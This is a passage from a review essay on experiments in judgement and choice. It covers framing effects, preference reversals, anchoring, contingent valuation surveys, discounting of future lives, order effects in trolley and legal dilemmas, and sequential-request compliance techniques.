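Another version of the objection is that the sure option is only half described. The standard wording gives both possible outcomes of the gamble, but for the sure option it mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. Kühberger reports experiments in which the framing effect disappeared when researchers completed the description of the sure option or removed part of the gamble's description. He and a colleague also had people rate each option on its own, and the frame changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. On this evidence, people are reacting to a description that contains only good news or only bad news, and their attitude to risk matters little.

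But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, which replicated DeKay and Dou's 2024 experiment in a more representative American sample, still found a framing effect when both options were fully described. It concludes that how the options are described explains only part of the effect. The "at least" reading and the missing half probably both contribute to the difference in the original problem.

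Sher and McKenzie offer a different defence of the respondents in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. They argue that two logically equivalent sentences can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. For example, people tend to call a glass "half full" when it has more in it than they expected. The same can apply to medical treatments. If half of all treatments are better than usual, and doctors give survival rates for 80 percent of the better ones and 40 percent of the rest, and death rates for the others, a patient who hears a survival rate can infer a 67 percent chance that the treatment is better than usual. A patient who hears a death rate can infer only a 25 percent chance. Patients would be foolish to ignore which rate the doctor chose, even though either can be calculated from the other.

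Sher and McKenzie find good evidence for this account when people evaluate a single thing, such as a treatment or beef described as 75 percent lean. They call its role in choices like the disease problem "less clear". Experiments assign the wording at random, so it carries no real information, but participants usually don't know this. Telling them that a coin toss had picked the wording would be one way to test how much of the effect comes from what they infer from it.

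McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that a reasonable person need not rank every pair of options. Suppose someone thinks that a point on one quality is worth between two and three points on another. They should prefer an option that scores 5 and 5 to one that scores 4 and 6, because giving up a point on the first quality gains only one on the second. But if the alternative scores 4 and 7.5, the gain is 2.5 points, which is within their range, so they can choose either. McKenzie and colleagues call this value imprecision, and distinguish it from value conflict, in which a person holds two conflicting standards and has no rule for deciding between them.

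This may mean that respondents aren't irrational, but it makes their answers less useful as measurements of their values. If someone's values permit both programmes, choosing one doesn't show that they rank it above the other. Something other than their values must then explain why so many people choose the programme the frame favours.

In another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's paper, people had a clear preference that did not show in their answers. The researchers asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 percent chance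 of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

Ambiguous numbers or values too vague to rank the options do not easily explain this, since nobody doubts that winning $250 is better than winning $240. The version with the amounts added up is therefore much better evidence of what people wanted. The disease problem has no such version, because calculation shows only that the two descriptions match, and a person still has to decide whether to gamble.

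### Framing in political arguments

Political framing is mostly emphasis framing, as when a politician presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian duty or as a burden on the budget. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing, with 64,083 participants. The average effect on attitudes was d = 0.41. It was 0.18 in the more realistic experiments where people also saw a competing frame, and the effect on behaviour was 0.11.

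If attitudes to a policy follow a bell curve and half of the comparison group support it, an effect of 0.41 would raise support to about 66 percent, 0.18 to about 57 percent and 0.11 to about 54 percent. Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict the drop under competition, since a second frame brings the opposing considerations back to mind. On most political issues, at least two sides argue in public, so experiments with a single frame probably exaggerate how much framing changes opinion outside the laboratory.

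The small effect on behaviour could mean that frames change what people report more than what they value. Kühberger reviews a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food that found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.82 on attitudes and 0.05 on intentions. But habits, costs and opportunities also affect behaviour, so a person whose view of a policy really has changed may still not sign a petition or vote.

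### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a framing experiment the description changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic kept the description the same and changed only the form of the answer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they showed that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, in a 1990 column on such reversals, gave this pair:

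| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 8 in 9 | $4 | $3.56 |
| Long shot | 1 in 9 | $40 | $4.44 |

In one study, 71 percent of people chose the safer bet, and 67 percent named a higher selling price for the long shot. The same people did both tasks, so at least 38 percent must have reversed their ranking.

Either ranking is reasonable by itself, but someone willing to trade on both can lose money. Suppose a person values the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, yet would choose the safer bet over the long shot. They should be willing to buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for $3. They would then have no bet and be $2 poorer.

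Many economists suspected that preference reversals came from careless answers to hypothetical questions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to discredit the result by using real payoffs and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Random mistakes are also a poor explanation, because they should lead many people to make the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher, which is much rarer.

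Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Someone who says it is worth $5 will often choose $4 in cash over it. This is probably because a price is an amount of money, so people naming one start from the $40 prize and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they think more about the chance of winning.

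The stated price seems to be the less accurate answer if choices between a bet and cash are the standard. A defender of the distorted-report account could therefore recommend that researchers ask people to choose instead of asking for prices. But choosing may also be biased, towards whichever feature seems most important, and there is no obvious third method for deciding which answer is more accurate. Reversals like these are part of Slovic's case that preferences are constructed.

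### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether people have any definite price in mind for ordinary goods. They showed business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that some of them would really buy something based on their answers.

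The digits had no bearing on what the products were worth, yet students with high digits offered much more. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. But more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The irrelevant number changed how much students offered, but they still ranked the products sensibly, hence the paper's title.

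A second experiment used unpleasant noises, which have no market price. People in one group first said whether they would listen to a noise for 10 cents, and people in another group said whether they would do it for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

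If valuation generally works this way, orderly answers are poor evidence of stable values. People would offer more for better wine and demand more to hear longer noises even if the first number they happened to consider had set the whole scale, so an economist could not infer from this pattern that they knew what these things were worth to them.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is smaller and less reliable than it first appeared. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof reported that an openly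 random price had no detectable effect on the price people asked for a bottle of wine. However, a 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average correlation of just under 0.3 between the number people considered first and the value they then gave.

The evidence is much firmer for factual estimates. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, numbers that were clearly too high or too low consistently pulled people's guesses towards them on questions such as the population of Chicago. People who have no idea of the answer may reasonably suspect that a number in the question is a clue. They have no reason to suspect this when the number comes from their own social security card, so it makes sense that the effect on prices is more fragile.

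McKenzie and colleagues think that value imprecision helps to explain coherent arbitrariness. If someone values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, they can reasonably name any first price in that range, but their later prices should be consistent with it. This explanation seems right for modest effects. A range from $16 to $56 for a keyboard would be a lot of imprecision, but the replications make it doubtful that ranges are usually so wide.

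### Surveys that price public goods

Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for things such as cleaner water. Large sums of money came to depend on these surveys after the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. American law allowed claims for the loss of nature that most people would never visit, and surveys were the main way to estimate that loss. Exxon paid for much of the early research criticising the method.

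The best-known criticism is that people's answers hardly depend on how much they would get. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If so, an answer of $80 might show that someone cares about birds, but not how much they value saving a given number of them.

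Practitioners reply that the bird survey was a bad one. It also described the three numbers to people as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the bird population, which made the programmes look nearly alike. The interviewers recruited people in shopping malls, where few would think hard about the question. A person may also sensibly care less about the last thousand birds than about the first. The economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them people were willing to pay more for a larger amount of the good.

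In 1993 a panel for the American government's ocean agency, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, accepted that careful surveys could give courts a starting figure for damages, but only under strict conditions. One condition was that answers respond adequately to the size of the programme. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train later reviewed 109 studies that had tested this condition. About a third passed, about 15 percent failed, and the rest had mixed results.

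Even passing these tests may not mean much, because most check only whether people offer significantly more for the larger programme, and with enough respondents, $88 against $80 would pass. Critics therefore prefer an adding-up test. One group prices a whole improvement, a second prices the first part of it, and a third prices the second part on the understanding that they already have the first. The prices of the two parts should add up to the price of the whole. Diminishing interest in further improvements can't explain a mismatch, because the third group's price already allows for it. When Desvousges, Mathews and Train tried this with improvements to rivers and lakes, the parts added up to about three times the whole. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a court a monetary value, although the answers might still show which of several projects people care about most.

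### How many future lives equal one life now

Governments face a harder version of this problem when they spend money on risks that last for generations, such as buried nuclear waste, because they need to decide how much a life saved in a century counts against a life saved today. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney (1994) tried to find out the public's view by surveying about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two programmes with the same cost, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 50 years, and said that the government could afford only one. The researchers varied the number of lives and the delay to estimate the point at which the median respondent would find the programmes equally good.

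For the median respondent, one life today was worth six lives in 25 years, or 45 lives in 100 years. These ratios imply annual discount rates of about 7.4 percent and 3.9 percent. A constant rate of 7.4 percent would make one life today worth nearly 1,300 lives in a century, so the answers don't fit the steady discounting that economists usually apply to money. But at either rate, the public seems to care very little about people living a hundred years from now.

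Shane Frederick (2003) showed in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* that this conclusion depends on how the question is asked. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad, which implies a discount rate of zero. Other ways of asking also gave answers very different from those to the programme question. Depending on the question used, preventing 1,000 deaths a century from now would count as much as saving 1,000 people today, or as much as saving 22.

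The two questions are not equivalent, however. The programme question describes what a government would do, and people can doubt that it would work as described. Some of Cropper's respondents said that society would have found another way to save the people in the future programme by then. Such a person may value future lives as much as present ones and still choose the present programme, because they expect it to save more people who would otherwise die.

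Beliefs about progress could account for much of the apparent indifference to future people, though perhaps not all of it. If people valued all lives equally, the 45-to-1 ratio would mean that they expected only about 2 percent of the future deaths to happen without the programme, which is very optimistic. If they expected 10 percent to happen, a ratio of 4.5 to 1 would remain unexplained, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year.

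Frederick's comparison of two deaths removes most of these doubts, since both deaths are certain to happen, but it has weaknesses too. "Equally bad" is a respectable answer, and an easy one because the person doesn't have to give up a life now to save one later. The answer is also coarse, so someone who thought a death in 100 years slightly less bad might well choose it as the nearest option. People who endorse equality between generations in general may also feel stronger duties to those alive today when there is money for only one programme, which would be a value conflict of the kind McKenzie and colleagues describe.

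A government that has to use one of these figures should check whether its calculation already accounts for future progress. Analysts often estimate separately how many future deaths medicine or engineering will prevent anyway. If they then apply the 45-to-1 ratio to the remaining deaths, they count the same progress twice, once in their own forecast and once in the respondents' guesses. A better survey would tell people to assume that nobody will find another way to save the future group, and then ask them to choose between the programmes. If the ratio stayed near 45 to 1, there would be a much stronger case that people really are indifferent to future people.

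## Experiments on moral dilemmas

To answer a survey question about saving lives now or in a century, people have to make a moral judgement and guess about the future. Moral philosophers try to avoid the guesswork by inventing cases with fixed outcomes. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

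The traditional defence of this pair of judgements is the *doctrine of double effect*, according to which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The man's body stops the trolley, so killing him is the means of saving the five. The death of the person on the side track is a side effect, because that person plays no part in the rescue.

In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people's judgements of such cases depended on the order in which they read them, and on whether the cases were worded in terms of killing or saving. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) explains that later experiments found the order effect works mostly in one direction. People who have just judged the footbridge case are less willing to approve of pulling the switch, but judging the switch case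 first does little to change what people think of pushing the man.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman measured this in a large American sample of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, had them rate each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone judged the switch case and one other, which involved either pushing a person into the trolley's path or dropping them there through a trapdoor:

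| Act | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Dropping someone through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pushing someone | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so ratings of pulling the switch went from mildly good to slightly bad. The other two acts seemed a little less bad after the switch case, so the asymmetry in this sample was one of degree.

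### Why the effect runs mostly one way

One explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look it. Someone who has condemned killing one person to save five may feel awkward about approving of it in another case a minute later. But this wish alone should shift both judgements equally, so the explanation must also assume that some judgements are held too firmly to change easily. The ratings fit this loosely, since the act that people condemned most when they judged it first was also the one whose rating changed least.

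The psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann have proposed that the order effect depends on how ambiguous a case is. In the footbridge case nobody can save the five without killing the man, whereas a reader of the switch case can imagine that the diverted trolley stops in time. On this account, people's verdict on an ambiguous case shifts towards the one they have just given on a clear case. If so, the wording of the switch case partly causes the order effect, which should shrink when researchers state that the person on the side track will certainly die.

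Leloup and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in judgements of everyday accidents and attempted injuries. They expected questions about punishment to be more ambiguous than questions about wrongness, because people consider both intention and outcome when they punish but mostly intention when they judge wrongness. As they predicted, asking about wrongness first changed the answers about punishment, but not the other way around.

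*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) lists two more explanations. Wiegmann and Waldmann argue that the footbridge case makes one part of the causal story stand out, and that people then see the next case in the same way. Zachary Horne and colleagues suggest that people update their beliefs when their reaction to the footbridge case shows them that they don't believe in saving the most lives no matter what. On this account, their reaction to the switch case teaches them nothing so surprising. If so, people learn something about their values from answering the first question, and their second answer may be the better report of those values.

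All these explanations concern the order of whole cases. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, distinguish this from the order of facts within a single case, which seems to matter less. Leloup and colleagues had 37 students read 64 short stories in which someone did or did not mean to cause an injury, and did or did not cause one. The students then set a punishment from 0 to 6. They gave more weight to what they read last, but the significant differences were only 0.12 and 0.17 points.

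### Philosophers and the cases they teach

Some philosophers answer such findings with the *expertise defence*, which says that lay people may be easily swayed but professional philosophers judge these cases better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, had already tested this by comparing professional philosophers with academics in other fields and people outside academia. They used trolley cases, as well as pairs of cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it and pairs about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

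A 2015 follow-up experiment tested whether reflection or expertise reduces the order effect. Half of the participants received instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but their order effect was no smaller. Among the philosophers, 77 percent already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 percent said they had a stable opinion on them, and 20 percent claimed expertise. None of these groups had a significantly smaller order effect than other philosophers.

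Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that philosophers are no less subject to order effects than other academics, but one of their measures leaves this open. They counted how many people gave both trolley cases the same rating, which was much more common when the switch case came second. Their figures for ethics specialists and other philosophers imply a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two orders among philosophers. The figures for the whole sample then imply a gap of about 27 points among everyone else. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08), so it could be chance. The study shows that training in philosophy doesn't remove this effect, but it was too small to rule out that training halves it.

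However, ethics specialists, who should know the cases best, had a larger gap than other philosophers. Among the 99 specialists, 26 percent gave equal ratings when the switch case came first and 56 percent when it came second. The difference between specialists and other philosophers wasn't statistically significant either, and it was one of many comparisons.

The same participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Of the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79 percent in the "die" version, a difference of 47 points. The difference among the other academics was 40 points. Nearly two thirds of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects.

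Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against Mandel's "at least" reading of the numbers. They argue that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact, but the frame influenced them just as much. They also note that when people answered a second problem in the opposite frame, their choices moved towards those typical of the first frame, although the second problem was worded the same as for people who saw that frame first. This is good evidence that Mandel's reading can't be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, because someone could read the number as a minimum and also want to match their earlier choice.

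Other irrelevant details influence philosophers too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that philosophers' judgements depended on whether they imagined acting themselves or watching someone else act. The bias was about as large as in other people, though it went in the opposite direction. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that further studies have confirmed order effects in philosophers.

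### Whether order also changes people's principles

Philosophers who accept that a particular judgement is shaky might rely on general principles instead, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman ended their 2012 experiment with a question about one such principle, the doctrine of double effect. They asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, reports that 62 percent of philosophers who had read the switch case before the footbridge case endorsed the doctrine by answering "worse", compared with 46 percent of those who had read the footbridge case first.

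When the moral-luck cases were also ordered to favour the same kind of answer, the difference grew to 70 versus 28 percent. Even among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, it was 62 versus 29 percent. Schwitzgebel thinks the philosophers judged the cases first, partly influenced by their order, and then chose a principle to justify their judgments. People can fluently justify their answers after the fact, and will even defend moral answers that an experimenter has secretly altered.

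But the effect on principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first, and 62 percent after reading it second. The margin of error allowed for an effect of up to 6 points in the original direction, well short of the original 16. However, the second experiment differed in several ways. Half of the participants saw the trapdoor instead of the push, half were told to reflect, and everyone answered the disease-type problems before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones without knowing about the earlier research. Their endorsement rates in the two orders were 55 and 54 percent, but a 16-point effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

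The 2015 experiment did find that the cases people read could influence which principle they endorsed. Participants judged whether harming someone face to face is morally better or worse than harming them less personally, if it helps several others. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 percent said "better", compared with 22 percent of those who had read about pushing someone to their death. The effect was smaller than the one in 2012, and part of it may be sensible, since a vivid example can remind someone of what a principle implies.

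### Two cases before the same court

Jurors and judges also decide similar cases one after another. In common-law countries, where earlier rulings guide later courts, which case happens to come first could shape the law for a long time. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) ran five studies with a total of 1,023 people. Three of the studies tested the effect of case order.

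In the first, 199 British adults played a judge. A hospital patient wanted to take his own life on the premises so that doctors could use his organs to save two others, and the participants decided whether to grant the request. In one case the patient had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. The second study asked about 200 people to act as jurors in two cases based on a real prosecution of 1884. Three shipwrecked sailors are starving. In one case the captain and mate secretly decide to kill and eat the apprentice, and in the other all three draw lots and the captain loses. A third study, with 300 people, presented the apprentice's case either alone or after the captain's. These are the shares who gave the lenient verdict, meaning that they granted the request or acquitted the sailors:

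| Case | Lenient when judged first or alone | Lenient when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression | 21% | 9% |
| Captain killed after drawing lots | 63% | 52% |
| Apprentice killed in secret (second study) | 29% | 18% |
| Apprentice killed in secret (third study) | 29% | 8% |

The drops for the captain's case and for the apprentice's case in the second study were not significant. However, people in that study also rated the apprentice's killers as clearly less reasonable when their case came second. Troop and Lagnado stress that judgements of the apprentice's case moved away from those of the more sympathetic captain's case. A wish to be consistent would have brought the two sets of judgements closer. They also conclude that, as with the trolley, one case in each pair was stable and the other changeable, because only one of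 the two average ratings changed significantly.

All five shares fell, so a simpler explanation may be that people were harsher on whichever case came second. That wouldn't explain the trolley results, where pushing and dropping someone were both rated more mildly when they came second, but it could explain much of the legal results. Researchers could test this by putting an unrelated case first. If verdicts on the apprentice's killers were still harsher, the captain's case would have had little to do with the change.

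Troop and Lagnado tested whether the captain's case makes people think of a fairer method, drawing lots. In the third study, they gave some people the apprentice's case alone, with a prosecutor who pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots. The conviction rate was 75 percent with this argument and 71 percent without it. In a later study, the prosecutor told the true story of a whaling crew who did draw lots, and 68 percent convicted, compared with 63 percent in a control group. Because information about the lottery had so little effect, Troop and Lagnado doubt that it explains the order effect.

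I think the whaling study is too weak to support that doubt. When Troop and Lagnado asked afterwards what the sailors could have done differently, 37 percent of people who had read the story mentioned a lottery or an agreement, compared with 9 percent of the others. So the story led only about 28 more people in 100 to think of one. Suppose that judging the captain's case makes nearly everyone think of one, and that this alone explains the 21-point drop in acquittals in the third study. The story should then have raised convictions by about 6 points, close to the 5 observed.

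These experiments don't show whether legal training would reduce the effect of order, because almost all the participants were lay people and no study compared them with judges or lawyers. No participant was told to ignore the earlier case, or to reconsider it after the later one. Troop and Lagnado had students discuss the apprentice's case in groups of up to six, and 72 percent convicted, the same as among students who decided alone. But these students judged only one case, so the result cannot show whether a jury's discussion would reduce the effect of order.

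### How far the results undermine moral intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine trust in moral intuitions, the judgements people make without consciously inferring them from anything else. Whether it is wrong to pull the switch can't depend on which case someone read first, so if a person would approve in one order and disapprove in the other, one of those answers must be mistaken. Someone who can't tell which of their intuitions would change in this way needs an independent reason to rely on any of them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that it matters how often framing changes a judgement, and that most judgements in the pooled studies don't change.

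Her claim is possible but mostly unproven by the bounds used for the reporters experiment. Between 24 and 99 percent of people gave a verdict on the patient with multiple sclerosis that depended on the order of the cases. Between 47 and 89 percent of philosophers would have chosen differently in the disease-type problems if they had seen the other frame. The bounds settle the matter only where verdicts were lopsided. In the third legal study, for example, at most 38 percent of people would have changed their verdict on the apprentice's killers, so a majority would not. The lower bounds are harder to trust here than in the reporters experiment, since judging one case can apparently make later judgements either more or less similar to it.

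A person who would give opposite verdicts in the two orders is right in only one of them, so a random order makes them wrong half the time. If the lower figures are right, order would make at least 12 percent of verdicts about the patient with multiple sclerosis wrong, and framing would make at least 23 percent of the philosophers' choices wrong, assuming there is a right choice. Most of us would still treat judgments that were wrong that often as evidence, but we wouldn't base a serious decision on them alone.

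Published effects are probably larger than the typical effect. In 2021, Kelsey McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues combined 146 experiments that compared moral judgements when the same outcomes were described in positive or negative terms. The average effect was d = 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias. If half of one group approved of an act, an effect of 0.22 would mean that about 59 percent of the other group did. This supports Demaree-Cotton on this kind of framing, but the meta-analysis did not cover the order of cases.

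Sinnott-Armstrong's point about not knowing which intuitions to trust is harder to answer. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order. In the second legal study, 61 percent of people said the first case had not influenced their second verdict. They were somewhat less likely than the others to give two different verdicts (31 versus 45 percent), but the difference was not significant, and giving the same verdict twice can also be a sign of influence.

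Researchers choose trolley problems and similar dilemmas because they set one strong intuition against another. The results give little reason to doubt the belief that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, which hardly anyone would change after reading such a dilemma. It seems reasonable to demand independent support for an intuition about a contested case, but excessive to demand it for every moral belief.

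### When a second answer differs for a reason

Both sides of this dispute treat order as an irrelevant influence, but the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell see its effect as evidence of *consistency reasoning*, in which people compare similar cases and revise a judgement that doesn't fit. Someone decides that pushing the man is wrong, then reads the switch case, sees no morally relevant difference, and infers that pulling the switch is wrong too. If so, order changes the second answer because the person has reasoned from the first. Kumar and Campbell think such reasoning has also contributed to moral progress, such as the decline of racism.

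Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the experiments measured consistency reasoning. Ambiguity, causal structure and belief updating could all produce the same ratings, and experiments support at least some of these explanations. They add that answers to trolley dilemmas may be poor evidence of how people come to reject slavery. Finally, they call the effects small, because in the 2012 experiment the rating for pulling the switch moved by only half a point on average, less than a tenth of the scale. In 2015 the shift was a full point, a sixth of the distance from 1 to 7, and it crossed the neutral mark. That is still much less than a change from accepting slavery to rejecting it, and no one has followed people for long enough to see whether such changes last and add up.

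Their first objection seems right to me. But the experiments don't count against consistency reasoning either, because each person gives their first rating before they have another case to compare it with. Someone who approves of pulling the switch, then reads the footbridge case and realises that they should have disapproved of both, has no chance to revise the first rating. So careful reasoners who read the cases in opposite orders could end up agreeing even though their recorded ratings differ.

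The question about double effect is more informative, because everyone answered it after reading both cases. In 2012 the order of the cases made a 16-point difference to the answers, which is hard to explain if philosophers had weighed the two cases against each other and revised whichever judgement seemed weaker. In 2015 it made almost none. A better test would let people change both ratings after reading both cases. If the two groups then agreed, the order effect would be temporary, but if they still disagreed, the order would have decided which of two conflicting intuitions each person kept.

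## Experiments on sequential commitment

The researchers in the trolley and shipwreck experiments had no stake in which verdict people gave second. Canvassers and salespeople do, and they may choose an earlier request to make a later yes more likely. Psychologists have tested this kind of sequential commitment since the 1960s, mostly by counting how many people agree. But people can agree to a request without caring any more about its purpose, so higher compliance doesn't by itself show that these techniques change what people value.

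### Small requests before large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966. In one of them, a man phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to answer a few questions about their household soaps for a consumer group. Three days later he phoned again with a much larger request. Would they let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product? There were 36 women in each group:

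| Before the large request | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered the questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but he did not ask the questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the consumer group, with no request | 27.8% |
| Had no earlier call | 22.2% |

The visits never took place, so these figures show what the women agreed to and not what they would have gone through with.

The other experiment asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front garden. About two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of them for a smaller favour:

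| Earlier request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

The safe-driving petition worked no better than either request about California's beauty. It should have worked better if signing it had made people care more about road safety, so this is some evidence that the favours made people more willing to help in general without changing their view of road safety. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points.

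Later experiments found much smaller effects on average. Meta-analyses by Arthur Beaman and colleagues in 1983 and James Dillard and colleagues in 1984 found a correlation of about 0.1 between getting the small request and agreeing to the large one. If half of all people agree to the large request, that correlation means about 55 percent agree after getting the small request and 45 percent agree without it, a difference about a third as large as in the soap experiment. In nearly half of the studies that Beaman's team reviewed, the small request had no effect or made people less likely to agree.

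Jerry Burger's 1999 review explains some of this variation. The technique works better when people carry out the small request. It can backfire when the same person makes the large request straight afterwards, perhaps because people who have just done a favour feel they have done enough.

### Hidden costs and excessive requests

In *low-balling*, the questioner gets agreement on attractive terms and then reveals a drawback. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1978 by phoning students to recruit them for an experiment that started at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the time before asking, 31 percent agreed and 24 percent turned up. When the caller got a yes first and then mentioned the time, 56 percent agreed and 53 percent turned up. The sample was only about 60 students, but the result is more convincing than a count of promises because the study also measured attendance.

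The *door-in-the-face* technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it. In a 1975 experiment, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. Nobody agreed. The same person then asked whether they would take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50 percent said yes. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17 percent agreed, and 25 percent agreed when the requester described the larger commitment without asking for it.

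That experiment had 72 participants. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated it in Germany with 410 people and reported in 2021 that compliance rates were very similar to the original. The original result was therefore probably not a fluke or peculiar to American students in the 1970s.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that door-in-the-face had a correlation of about 0.13 with saying yes but only 0.05 with doing what was asked, a correlation that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional people who said yes may have just wanted to end an awkward conversation.

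### Why earlier requests raise compliance

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s, holds that people partly work out what they are like by observing what they do. Someone who has signed a petition may conclude that they are public-spirited and then act accordingly. This fits Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, in which doing a favour for one cause made people more willing to help another when a stranger asked two weeks later.

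But self-perception theory makes the wrong prediction for door-in-the-face, since people who have just refused to help young offenders should see themselves as less helpful. The evidence for it on foot-in-the-door is also mixed. David Gorassini and James Olson found in 1995 that a small favour could change how helpful people thought they were without making them more likely to grant the next request. Burger and David Caldwell reported better evidence for the theory in 2003, when they found that the effect was weaker if people were paid for the small favour and so could attribute it to the money.

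Another explanation is that people want their actions to be consistent. Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom developed a questionnaire to measure how much people care about this, and found in 1995 that the foot-in-the-door worked better on those with high scores. Low-balling seems to depend more on an obligation to a particular person than on a general wish to be consistent, although a student who refuses does have to go back on a yes. Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that low-balling worked when the person who got the original agreement also revealed the drawback, but not when somebody else did.

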